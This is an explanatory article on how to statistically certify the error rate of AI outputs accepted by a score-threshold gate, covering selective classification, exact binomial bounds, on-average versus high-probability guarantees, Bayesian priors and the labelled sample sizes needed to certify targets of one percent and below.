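# Guaranteeing the error rate of AI outputs accepted by a predicted-success gate

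## What it means to guarantee the error rate of accepted outputs

A predicted-success gate is a rule for deciding which outputs of an AI system to use. Each output gets a score before anyone knows whether the output is correct. The gate accepts outputs whose scores reach a threshold and refuses the rest, which usually go to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes gates for agents that execute a tool call or hand it to a human, moderation systems that decide whether to block a comment, and clinical models that commit to a diagnosis or pass the case on.

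A gate is supposed to keep errors rare among the outputs it accepts. The operator has only a limited number of checked outputs with which to assess the actual error rate, and certification theory concerns what the operator can prove from them.

### The gate and its terms

Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer questions a week. A language model drafts an answer to each one, and a second program gives each draft a *predicted-success score*, s, between 0 and 1. The model's own stated confidence could also serve as the score. If s is at least the *threshold*, t, which here is 0.9, the draft goes straight to the customer; otherwise a member of staff writes the reply. Suppose 2,000 drafts reach the threshold.

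Three probabilities describe how this gate behaves:

- coverage = P(s ≥ t), the share of all drafts that the gate accepts, here 20 percent
- joint error rate = P(wrong and s ≥ t)
- accepted error rate = P(wrong | s ≥ t) = joint error rate / coverage

The literature calls the accepted error rate "selective risk". All three refer to the *deployment distribution*, which is all the questions the desk would receive if conditions stayed as they are. Nobody observes all of these questions, so the company has to infer the accepted error rate from a *certification sample*, a set of cases that resemble deployment traffic and that someone has labelled as correct or wrong.

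The company also picks a *target error rate*, α, which is the highest accepted error rate it will tolerate, for instance 1 percent. It then picks a *failure probability*, δ, which is the highest chance it will tolerate that an unlucky sample leads it to certify a gate whose accepted error rate is above α, for instance 5 percent. A *certificate* is a statement that the accepted error rate is at most α, issued by a procedure that wrongly certifies a gate with probability at most δ.

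Only accepted cases can be used to estimate the accepted error rate. If the company labels 1,000 random drafts at 20 percent coverage, about 200 of them count, and the exact number varies by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) explains why this variation doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Once the number of accepted cases is known, those cases are a random sample from the accepted part of the traffic. A bound that fails with probability at most δ for every possible number of accepted cases also fails with probability at most δ overall.

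### Where the idea comes from

Long before language models existed, engineers working on character recognition studied machines that could decline to answer. C. K. Chow analysed this "reject option" in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. Chow's rule rejects an input whenever no candidate class is clearly more probable than the others. It assumes that the designer knows the underlying probabilities completely, which is rarely true, and later work found that the rule is no longer optimal when those probabilities are estimated with errors.

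The modern vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option, defined coverage and risk much as above, and dropped the assumption of a known distribution. They wanted a system that takes an error limit (their example is 2 percent) and a finite training sample, and returns a classifier that meets the limit with high probability while refusing as little as possible. Their theorems cover the special case in which at least one of the learner's candidate classifiers is never wrong. If the set of candidates is finite, a learner can avoid all errors and still guarantee some coverage. But if the candidates are linear classifiers, a learner that must avoid all errors has to refuse every input on some distributions.

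Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks with a more modest aim. They took as given a trained network and any score that ranks its outputs, and used labelled cases only to choose the threshold. With a target error rate of 1 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their gate accepted about 79 percent of the held-out images, and the network mislabelled 0.92 percent of those. Methods for certifying language-model outputs still follow this pattern.

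### Four error rates that are easy to confuse

"At most 1 percent errors" can refer to at least four quantities, and guaranteeing one does not guarantee the others.

The accepted error rate and the joint error rate have different denominators. Suppose the support desk has a joint error rate of 1 percent, so that 100 wrong answers reach customers for every 10,000 questions. Only 2,000 answers reach customers, so 100 / 2,000 = 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. With the same joint rate, the accepted error rate would be 2 percent at 50 percent coverage and 10 percent at 10 percent coverage. A gate that accepts 1 percent of traffic or less meets a 1 percent joint target even if every answer it accepts is wrong.

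The two rates suit different purposes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, recommend the conditional rate for a system with a fixed threshold, when the goal is to tell a patient how reliable an accepted diagnosis is. They recommend the joint rate for comparing systems across many thresholds, because it measures the risk of an undetected failure for any incoming case, before the gate has accepted or rejected it. For the support desk, the joint rate tracks the total number of bad answers sent per week, while the conditional rate is more useful to a customer reading an answer.

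Raising the threshold can only remove accepted answers, so it never increases the joint error rate, but it can increase the accepted error rate. If 20 of 2,000 accepted answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 500 correct ones, the accepted error rate rises from 1 percent to 1.33 percent. This difference matters for conformal risk control, which requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

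The third quantity is the share of errors in one finite batch. If a gate's accepted error rate is exactly 1 percent, its next 200 accepted answers will contain two errors on average, but about 32 percent of such batches will contain three or more, which puts their error share above 1 percent. Three errors in a batch of 200 therefore don't prove that the certificate was false. A limit on the batch share that holds for at least 95 batches in 100 would have to allow five errors, or 2.5 percent. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), which concerns routing questions between a fast model and an expert one, formally distinguishes the error in a finite test batch from the error in the whole population, and its result for the batch needs an extra allowance for chance.

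Finally, the accepted error rate can differ from the chance that a given answer is wrong. Suppose that 1,800 of the week's 2,000 accepted answers concern passwords and deliveries, with 9 errors among them, and the other 200 concern customs duties, with 11 errors. The accepted error rate is 20 / 2,000, or 1 percent, but answers about customs duties are wrong 5.5 percent of the time. The 1 percent figure is the right chance of error only for someone who knows nothing about the answer except that it passed the gate. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) cites a proof that no method can provide a guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions. A company can partly address this by certifying customs questions as a separate group, as Priye and colleagues do for tools, policy categories and patient subgroups, but it then needs enough labelled cases in every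 group.

### Why an observed rate is not a guarantee

Suppose the company checks 50 accepted answers and finds no errors. The observed error rate is zero, which looks well below 1 percent.

A much worse gate could easily have produced the same result. If the true accepted error rate is r, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is (1 − r)^50. For r = 1 percent this is 61 percent. For r = 3 percent it is still 22 percent, so a gate with three times the tolerated error rate gets through the check spotless more than one time in five. The chance falls to 5 percent only when

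(1 − b)^50 = 0.05, that is, b = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8 percent.

With a failure probability of 5 percent, zero errors in 50 cases lets us claim an error rate of at most 5.8 percent, but no lower. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the general form of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson or exact binomial bound, which handles any number of observed errors.

A gate with a true error rate above 5.8 percent would produce a sample this clean less than one time in twenty. The 5.8 percent is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be far lower. It also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 5 percent chance of being above 5.8 percent, since the true rate is a fixed number and only the sample is random.

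Filtering by a sensible score nearly always improves accuracy, but showing an improvement doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) argues that a practical question-answering system also needs a limit on the error rate of the answers it returns, set in advance by the user.

### Guarantees with high probability and guarantees on average

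So far the threshold has been fixed at 0.9. In practice, the company often chooses it using labelled cases, so the chosen threshold, t̂, and its accepted error rate, R(t̂), depend on which cases were sampled. Two kinds of guarantee account for this, and people regularly confuse them.

A *high-probability guarantee* limits how often the sample leads to a bad gate:

P( R(t̂) > α ) ≤ δ,

where the probability runs over all the samples the company might have drawn. An *on-average guarantee* limits only the mean error over those possible samples. In Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, it takes the form

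E[ loss on the next case ] ≤ α,

where the expectation averages over the labelled cases and the next case together. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, define a version for accepted errors: the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of acceptances, again averaged over samples. They are explicit that this controls no particular threshold that a particular sample happens to produce.

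Suppose half of all possible samples lead to a gate with an accepted error rate of 0.2 percent and the other half to one with 1.8 percent, at equal coverage. The average is 1 percent, so a 1 percent on-average guarantee holds. But a company that draws one sample and runs one gate has an even chance of an accepted error rate of 1.8 percent, nearly twice its target.

Real cases are less extreme, though the frequencies are similar. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested gates on 13,859 data fields that the language model Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shop receipts. Only 49 percent of the fields were correct. With a 10 percent target, an on-average method gave a mean accepted error rate of 9.6 percent over 40 different splits of the data, but 47.5 percent of the splits exceeded the target. Some of those excesses are presumably batch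 noise, since Gurram measured each error rate on a finite test half. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) avoids that noise by calculating the true false-positive rate of a threshold set from control data to limit false positives. That rate exceeds the nominal level for 44 percent of the control samples one might draw.

Gurram also ran a high-probability method on the receipts. The share of splits over the limit fell to 3 percent, and coverage fell from about 32 percent of fields to 17. The stronger guarantee may not account for all of the drop in coverage, because the on-average method also used a better score.

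The guarantee a company needs depends on whether its errors are counted together across many gates. A vendor that recalibrates gates for hundreds of clients every week, and answers for the total number of mistakes, can reasonably accept a guarantee that holds on average. For a single gate calibrated on a single sample, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) observes that such a guarantee may be formally correct but offer limited reassurance.

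High-probability guarantees limit how often a gate's error rate exceeds the target, but not by how much. Also, δ limits the chance that a bad gate is certified, not the share of certificates that are false. If a developer submits 1,000 gates for certification at δ = 5 percent and all of them are worse than the target, up to about 50 will pass, and all of those certificates will be false. Wang and colleagues warn that their own theorem likewise gives no confidence conditional on a gate having passed.

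### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematics requires no assumptions about how the model works or what the traffic looks like, but it relies on four premises about the procedure the company followed.

- The model is frozen. The system that answers customers next month is the one that produced the labelled answers, with the same prompts and settings.
- The score and the threshold rule are frozen too. Either the threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the certification labels, or the company follows a selection procedure, fixed in advance, that accounts for the choice. Gurram shows what happens otherwise: when the same labelled fields served to train a flexible score and to set its threshold, the gate exceeded its 10 percent target in 95 percent of splits.
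- The labelled cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution. Fifty questions from one angry customer are not fifty independent cases. Fields on the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together, and Gurram estimates that this roughly halved the effective size of the sample.
- The labels are correct. If the checkers pass wrong answers as right, the certificate limits the rate of errors that checkers notice.

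Priye and colleagues give a similar list of things to settle before the certification sample arrives, and add the division into groups for anyone who wants a certificate for each group. On-average methods can replace independence with the slightly weaker condition that cases are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information and the next case is statistically like the labelled ones.

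Meeting the assumption of independent draws can reduce the share of outputs a gate accepts. Gurram's high-probability method accepted 17 percent of fields when it treated each field as independent. It accepted only 6 percent when it treated each receipt as independent, the assumption that fits the data, and the guarantee then covered the average error rate per receipt rather than the error rate over all accepted fields. A later section discusses what happens to a guarantee when deployment traffic drifts away from the sample.

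### Why a calibrated score is neither necessary nor sufficient

If a score were *perfectly calibrated*, developers could guarantee the error rate from the score alone, without a certification sample. Perfect calibration means that among all outputs with score 0.9, exactly 90 percent are correct, and likewise at every other value. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that a threshold of 0.8 on such a score keeps the error rate among accepted answers below 20 percent. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.99 would keep it to 1 percent.

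Calibration is not necessary, because a gate uses only the order of the scores. If every score at the support desk is halved and the threshold is halved to 0.45, the scores become badly calibrated, but the gate accepts exactly the same 2,000 answers with the same errors, so any certificate carries over unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this point for every order-preserving correction of the scores. In its image-classification experiments, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that can reorder scores slightly, clearly improved calibration but hardly changed how well the networks selected which inputs to refuse.

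Good measured calibration is also not sufficient. The argument from Luo and colleagues requires perfect calibration, but a developer can only estimate calibration from finite data. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting outputs into bins by score and averaging the gap between score and accuracy, weighted by bin size. A gate with a strict target operates in the top bin, which may contain very few outputs. Suppose 2 percent of outputs score above 0.99, with a mean score of 0.995, and 95 percent of them are correct. The gap of 4.5 percentage points adds only 0.0009 to the calibration error. The developer can then report excellent calibration while 5 percent of the outputs accepted by a gate at 0.99 are wrong, instead of 1 percent. To rule this out, the developer has to count errors among labelled outputs above the threshold, which is the purpose of a certification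 sample.

A perfectly calibrated score can still fail to separate correct drafts from incorrect ones. Suppose 92 percent of drafts are correct and every draft scores 0.92. The score is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold up to 0.92 accepts every draft, with an 8 percent error rate, and any higher threshold accepts none.

A good ranking helps more, and Luo and colleagues train language models directly to rank their correct answers above their wrong ones. But as Wang and colleagues note, a reliable ranking does not control the error rate by itself either, because someone still has to find the point in the ranking where errors become too frequent. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds without any assumptions about the score. If the support desk had assigned its scores at random, every threshold would give an accepted error rate equal to the model's overall rate of 8 percent, and a valid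 procedure would refuse to certify a 1 percent error rate except with probability δ.

A poor score therefore lowers coverage, which is a reason to ask for coverage alongside any certificate. A gate that refuses everything makes no errors, and its accepted error rate is undefined, as Wang and colleagues specify for their version of the rate. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) finds that the methods it reviews maximise or report coverage without guaranteeing it together with the error rate, and proposes requiring both at a stated confidence. El-Yaniv and Wiener had already defined an achievable result in 2010 as one where, with probability at least 1 − δ, risk is at most r and coverage is at least c.

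## The exact binomial bound for a fixed gate

Suppose the support desk fixes its threshold at 0.9 before anyone checks an answer. It then scores N drafts drawn at random from its traffic, and a careful person labels each one that passes. If k of the n accepted drafts are wrong, the company wants to know the largest error rate among accepted drafts that is still compatible with that count. The standard answer comes from *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934), which includes charts for reading off limits that would be correct in a chosen percentage of repeated samples.

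### Why the error count is binomial

Each draft is either refused, accepted and correct, or accepted and wrong. If the coverage is c and the accepted error rate is r, these outcomes have probabilities 1 − c, c(1 − r) and cr. The chance that exactly n of the N drafts are accepted and exactly k of those are wrong is then

P(n accepted, k wrong) = [C(N, n) cⁿ (1 − c)^(N−n)] × [C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^(n−k)],

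where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The first bracket is just the chance of n acceptances. Dividing by it leaves the second bracket, which is the binomial distribution: the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r. The coverage has dropped out, so nobody needs to know it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* uses the same three-way split to prove this for language-model answers.

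The number n is still random: with 5,000 drafts at 20 percent coverage, it averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 28. A bound that fails with probability at most δ for each possible n remains valid, because

P(bound fails) = Σ P(n) × P(bound fails | n) ≤ δ × Σ P(n) = δ,

which is the last step in the proof that Geifman and El-Yaniv give for a single threshold. If n happens to be zero, the bound is 100 percent and cannot fail.

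This argument is invalid if n depends on the labels. Zero errors in 299 accepted answers certify an error rate of at most 1 percent at δ = 5 percent, and so does one error in 473. A team might label 299 answers, find one error, and label another 174 in the hope that they contain none. Either sample size is valid if the team commits to it beforehand. If the team can instead continue after finding one error, a gate whose true error rate is just above 1 percent passes about 7.6 percent of the time.

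### From a test to a bound

Write F(k; n, r) for the chance that a gate with accepted error rate r makes k or fewer errors in n accepted cases:

F(k; n, r) = Σ C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, k.

A one-sided binomial test rejects a proposed rate r if F(k; n, r) is below δ, meaning that a gate with that rate would rarely do as well as this one did. As r rises, F falls steadily, so the test rejects every rate above some point and none below it. That point is the exact binomial bound, b, and it solves

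F(k; n, b) = δ.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) defines the same quantity as the largest true error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ.

To see why the bound works, let r be the true error rate. The bound fails if it falls below r, which happens exactly when the observed error count k is so low that F(k; n, r) < δ. Let k* be the highest such count. The probability of seeing k* errors or fewer is F(k*; n, r), so the bound fails with probability below δ. (If no such count exists, the bound cannot fail.) This holds for every r, so the company doesn't need to know r in advance.

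With zero errors, the equation gives b = 1 − δ^(1/n), which produces the 5.8 percent figure for 50 error-free cases. For other error counts, Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives b as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Statistical software computes this quantile in one call.

Geifman and El-Yaniv call this bound the tightest possible, while statisticians often complain that it is too conservative, and both are right. Suppose another bound also rises with the error count but is lower than b at some count k. If the true rate lies between the two bounds at k, the other bound fails whenever there are k errors or fewer, which happens with probability above δ. So no such bound can be lower than b at any count and still hold for every r. The bound b is conservative because errors come in whole numbers.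 With 1,000 accepted cases and a 1 percent target, the company can certify with up to four errors. A gate with a true error rate of exactly 1 percent makes four or fewer errors 2.9 percent of the time and five or fewer 6.6 percent of the time, so no cut-off gives exactly 5 percent.

### Two errors in 1,000 accepted answers

Suppose the checkers find 2 errors among 1,000 accepted answers, an observed error rate of 0.2 percent. To find the bound, we consider possible true error rates and calculate how often each would produce 2 or fewer errors in a sample of 1,000.

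| True accepted error rate | Chance of 2 or fewer errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67.7% |
| 0.4% | 23.8% |
| 0.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.628% | 5.0% |
| 1.0% | 0.27% |

At δ = 5 percent the bound is 0.628 percent, about three times the observed rate, so the company can issue its 1 percent certificate. It could have issued the same certificate with these two errors even at δ = 0.3 percent.

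Software asked for a "95 percent interval" usually returns a two-sided one, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of failure at each end. Its upper limit here is 0.72 percent. That limit is valid, but it has 97.5 percent confidence, which is stricter than the company asked for.

If the error rate among accepted answers were above 0.628 percent, a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain two or fewer errors less than 5 percent of the time. The bound applies to the average error rate over accepted traffic, so the rate for one kind of question or in next week's batch could exceed it.

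### Why the true rate does not have a 95 percent chance of lying below the bound

The 95 percent is the procedure's minimum success rate over all samples. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.628 percent, or that 95 percent of certified gates have true rates below their bounds. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the first misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and traces it to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards.

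The difference can be large. Suppose a vendor tests 1,000 gates on 299 accepted cases each and certifies those with no errors. Each certified gate has an exact bound of 0.997 percent. If 900 of the gates have a true error rate of 1.1 percent and 100 have a true error rate of 0.1 percent, about 33 of the bad gates and 74 of the good ones pass. The chance that a certified gate's true error rate is below its bound is then only 69 percent. With 900 good gates and 100 bad ones, the chance is above 99 percent. Each certified gate has the same data and bound in both cases, and only the mix of gates tested differs.

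Experience does not seem to protect people from this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95 percent interval, including the one about a 95 percent probability. Only about 2 percent recognised all six as false, and more experienced respondents did no better. People who receive a certificate are therefore likely to misread it unless its wording prevents this.

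### The Bayesian alternative

Giving a probability for the true rate requires an added assumption, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains is a *prior distribution* describing how plausible each rate was before the data came in. A beta distribution is the convenient choice for error rates. If the prior is beta(a, b), then after k errors in n cases the updated distribution, or posterior, is beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior acts roughly like extra labelled cases, where a is the number of errors and b is the number of correct answers.

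With no observed errors, the choice of prior matters a great deal. Suppose the company wants a 95 percent posterior probability that the accepted error rate is at most 1 percent. The number of clean cases it needs is:

- 298 with the uniform prior, beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible
- 191 with the Jeffreys prior, beta(½, ½), a common default that puts extra weight near 0 and 100 percent
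- 200 with a beta(1, 99) prior, whose mean is 1 percent
- none with a beta(1, 299) prior, whose mean is 0.33 percent and which meets the requirement before anyone labels a case.

The uniform prior nearly reproduces the exact bound, because it amounts to one additional correct answer. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) finds that, among common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the "rule of three", which puts the 95 percent upper limit at 3/n when n cases contain no errors. The Jeffreys prior is just as respectable but requires about a third fewer labels. A gate with a true error rate of 1 percent gets through 191 cases without an error 14.7 percent of the time, so a Jeffreys bound is not a certificate at δ = 5 percent.

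The uniform and Jeffreys priors disagree less once errors have been observed. With 2 errors in 1,000, the upper limit is 0.63 percent under the uniform prior and 0.55 percent under the Jeffreys prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* draws a different lesson from the conflict between default priors, which is to put real prior knowledge into the calculation. It also warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. This advice seems right for a company deciding how many staff to assign to checking, especially if it has records from earlier versions of the same gate. It is less helpful when the company has to convince a sceptical customer, who can reject the prior.

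### How other bounds compare

The formula taught in most introductory courses treats the observed error rate as normally distributed and sets the upper limit by adding a multiple of the estimated standard error. With no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper limit is also zero, even after only five cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a 20-question tool-use benchmark. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals from this formula contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. For 2 errors in 1,000 cases, the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.43 percent, but a gate with that true error rate would make 2 or fewer errors 19 percent of the time.

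Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, a better normal approximation. That is sensible advice for error bars on a benchmark, but a certificate's failure probability must stay within its stated limit when the true error rate equals the target. The one-sided Wilson bound exceeds that limit. It would certify 1 percent after 268 error-free cases, a result that a gate with a true error rate of 1 percent produces 6.8 percent of the time. Thulin leaves this bound out of the comparison because it performs so poorly. The exact bound is also only slightly higher than the best approximate ones. In large samples the difference averages about 1/(2n), or 0.05 percentage points at n = 1,000.

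Two other bounds do hold for every error rate, but need far more data. Hoeffding's inequality gives

b = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

and the empirical Bernstein bound, in the form proved by Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gives

b = k/n + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the losses. For a 1 percent target with no errors and δ = 5 percent, the requirements are as follows.

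- Exact: 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 cases.
- Empirical Bernstein: V = 0, so n − 1 ≥ 7 × 3.689 / (3 × 0.01) = 860.7, or 862 cases.
- Hoeffding: n ≥ 2.996 / (2 × 0.01²) = 14,978.7, or 14,979 cases.

With 2 errors in 1,000, the exact bound is 0.63 percent, the empirical Bernstein bound is 1.45 percent, and the Hoeffding bound is 4.07 percent, so only the exact bound certifies the gate at 1 percent.

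Langford's derivation shows why Hoeffding's inequality is so much looser than the exact bound. It starts from a Chernoff bound on the binomial tail, which at zero errors is still exactly (1 − b)ⁿ. It then replaces the exponent with a simpler quadratic expression, which turns (1 − b)ⁿ into e^(−2nb²). At b = 1 percent, each clean case multiplies the exact tail probability by 0.99 but Hoeffding's bound by 0.9998, so bringing Hoeffding's bound down to 5 percent takes about 50 times as many clean cases. The ratio is roughly 1/(2b), so it grows as the target gets stricter.

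The quadratic expression is a good approximation near an error rate of 50 percent, where the variance of right-or-wrong outcomes is highest, at 0.25. The variance falls to 0.0099 at an error rate of 1 percent, but Hoeffding's margin is the same width whatever the error rate.

Maurer and Pontil's bound does adapt, because it estimates the variance from the sample. With no errors, the square-root term is zero and the remainder shrinks like 1/n, as the exact bound does. It still needs almost three times as many cases as the exact bound, because it has to allow for the true variance being above zero even when the sample variance is zero. Part of this excess comes from splitting δ evenly between the mean and the variance. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that in large samples the even split makes the interval about 11 percent longer than necessary at δ = 5 percent.

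### Graded losses and weighted samples

For right-or-wrong labels, there is little reason to use anything except the exact binomial bound. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities are useful when the error total does not follow a binomial distribution.

This happens when outputs can be partly wrong. A system that extracts names from a document may find eight out of ten, so its loss on that document is a number between 0 and 1. Averages of such losses are not binomial, but both inequalities hold for any independent losses in that range. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) lists other options, including the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, which is one of the betting methods that a later section describes.

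*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared three bounds across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, some with graded losses and some with right-or-wrong ones. At strict targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a betting method 80. The Bernstein bound's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality depends on low variance and enough data. With fewer than 35 accepted cases at δ = 10 percent, it cannot beat the form of Hoeffding's inequality that Kotte uses. At looser targets, Hoeffding's inequality sometimes did better than the Bernstein bound.

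A company can also convert graded losses into binary ones. It can count a document as wrong if any name is missing and apply the exact bound to that stricter definition. Or it can round each loss at random, so that a loss of 0.2 becomes 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The rounded losses have the same mean as the originals and their sum is binomial, so the exact bound applies to the original average loss, though the rounding adds noise.

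Weighted samples cause a similar problem. Suppose customs questions make up 10 percent of accepted answers, but the company worries about them and labels 500 customs answers and 500 others. To estimate the average over real traffic, it must count each customs error as 0.2 of an error and each other error as 1.8. Two observed errors could then total 0.4, 2 or 3.6, but the binomial formula requires a count of equally weighted errors. The company can divide the weighted losses by 1.8 to put them between 0 and 1, apply one of the bounds for graded losses, and multiply the result by 1.8. Since it knows the traffic shares, it can instead compute an exact bound for each group at δ/2 and combine them as 0.1 × b(customs) + 0.9 × b(other). By the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances, both group bounds hold with probability at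 least 1 − δ.

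## How many labelled cases it takes to certify one percent and below

The exact binomial bound gives the error rate that a finished sample certifies. A company planning its labelling has to solve the same equation for the number of accepted answers to label, given the error rate it wants to certify.

### Error-free samples and the rule of three

The smallest sample that can certify a target is one without any errors. As before, such a sample must satisfy (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

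n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 1 percent target at δ = 5 percent, this is the figure of 299 cases from the previous section.

Medical statisticians use the formula to plan small trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can conclude at δ = 10 percent that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent.

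When α is small, −ln(1 − α) is close to α, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. So at δ = 5 percent the requirement is roughly n = 3/α, which is the *rule of three* mentioned earlier, solved for n. Both approximations make n slightly larger than necessary, so at α = 1 percent the rule gives 300 cases when 299 would be enough. At δ = 1 percent the constant is 4.6 instead of 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three, for samples above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

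| Target error rate | Error-free cases needed, δ = 5% | Error-free cases needed, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many cases, but a failure probability five times smaller needs only about 54 percent more. The support desk accepts 2,000 drafts a week, so to certify an error rate of at most 0.01 percent, it would have to check every accepted draft for 15 weeks and find no errors. A later section covers much lower targets.

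Even a perfect gate needs at least these numbers of cases to get a certificate from the exact bound, so it makes sense to check this requirement before labelling anything. *RubricWorld* (2026), which tests changes to the rubrics that language models use for grading, marks a quantity as "unsupported" if its sample is too small to meet the limit even with a perfect result.

Guarantees that hold only on average can need fewer labelled cases. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, calibrate a gate for mathematical answers on a few hundred labelled problems. Their method limits the expected share of all problems, answered or not, that receive a wrong answer. On one benchmark that share was 5.8 percent, against a target of 6.5 percent, but the gate submitted so few answers that about 26 percent of them were wrong.

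### Permitting a few errors

A plan that relies on an error-free sample fails at the first mistake. The company can instead decide in advance to permit k errors and label more cases. The requirement is then the smallest n for which F(k; n, α) ≤ δ, where F is the chance of k or fewer errors in n cases. For a 1 percent target:

| Errors permitted | Cases, δ = 5% | Cases, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 459 |
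| 1 | 473 | 662 |
| 2 | 628 | 838 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,001 |

At δ = 5 percent, the first permitted error costs 174 extra cases, the second 155 and the third 145.

Reliability engineers use nearly identical numbers. The US military standard *MIL-STD-690D* lists how long electronic components must run in tests to qualify for a given failure rate. To show a rate of at most 1 percent per 1,000 hours at 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer needs about 299,000 component-hours with no failures, 474,000 with one or 629,000 with two. The numbers differ slightly because the standard counts failures over continuous time instead of errors in separate cases.

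### The chance that a good gate passes

The tables so far say what a sample must look like to earn a certificate. They don't say how likely a good gate is to produce such a sample, which is its *pass probability*. Priye and colleagues, who call it certificate availability, give an exact formula. Let k* be the largest number of errors that still earns a certificate, meaning the largest k with F(k; n, α) ≤ δ. If the gate's true accepted error rate is r, then

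pass probability = F(k*; n, r).

If the sample is too small to certify the target even with no errors, the pass probability is zero. The target α and the failure probability δ set the pass mark k*, and the true error rate r determines how often the gate meets it.

Suppose the support desk's gate has a true error rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than its target. With 299 cases it passes only if it makes no errors, which has probability

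0.999²⁹⁹ = 74.1 percent.

With 473 cases it can make one error, and the probability is

0.999⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁷² = 91.8 percent.

The table below gives the pass probability for all four sample sizes at δ = 5 percent.

| Cases (errors permitted) | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 (0) | 74.1% | 55.0% | 22.3% |
| 473 (1) | 91.8% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| 628 (2) | 97.4% | 86.7% | 39.2% |
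| 773 (3) | 99.2% | 92.9% | 46.0% |

The smallest test rejects a gate with a tenth of the tolerated error rate about one time in four. To pass it 80 percent of the time, a gate needs a true error rate of about 0.075 percent, a thirteenth of the tolerated rate. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a gate's error rate is too high. A gate with half the tolerated error rate fails more often than not at every test size in the table.

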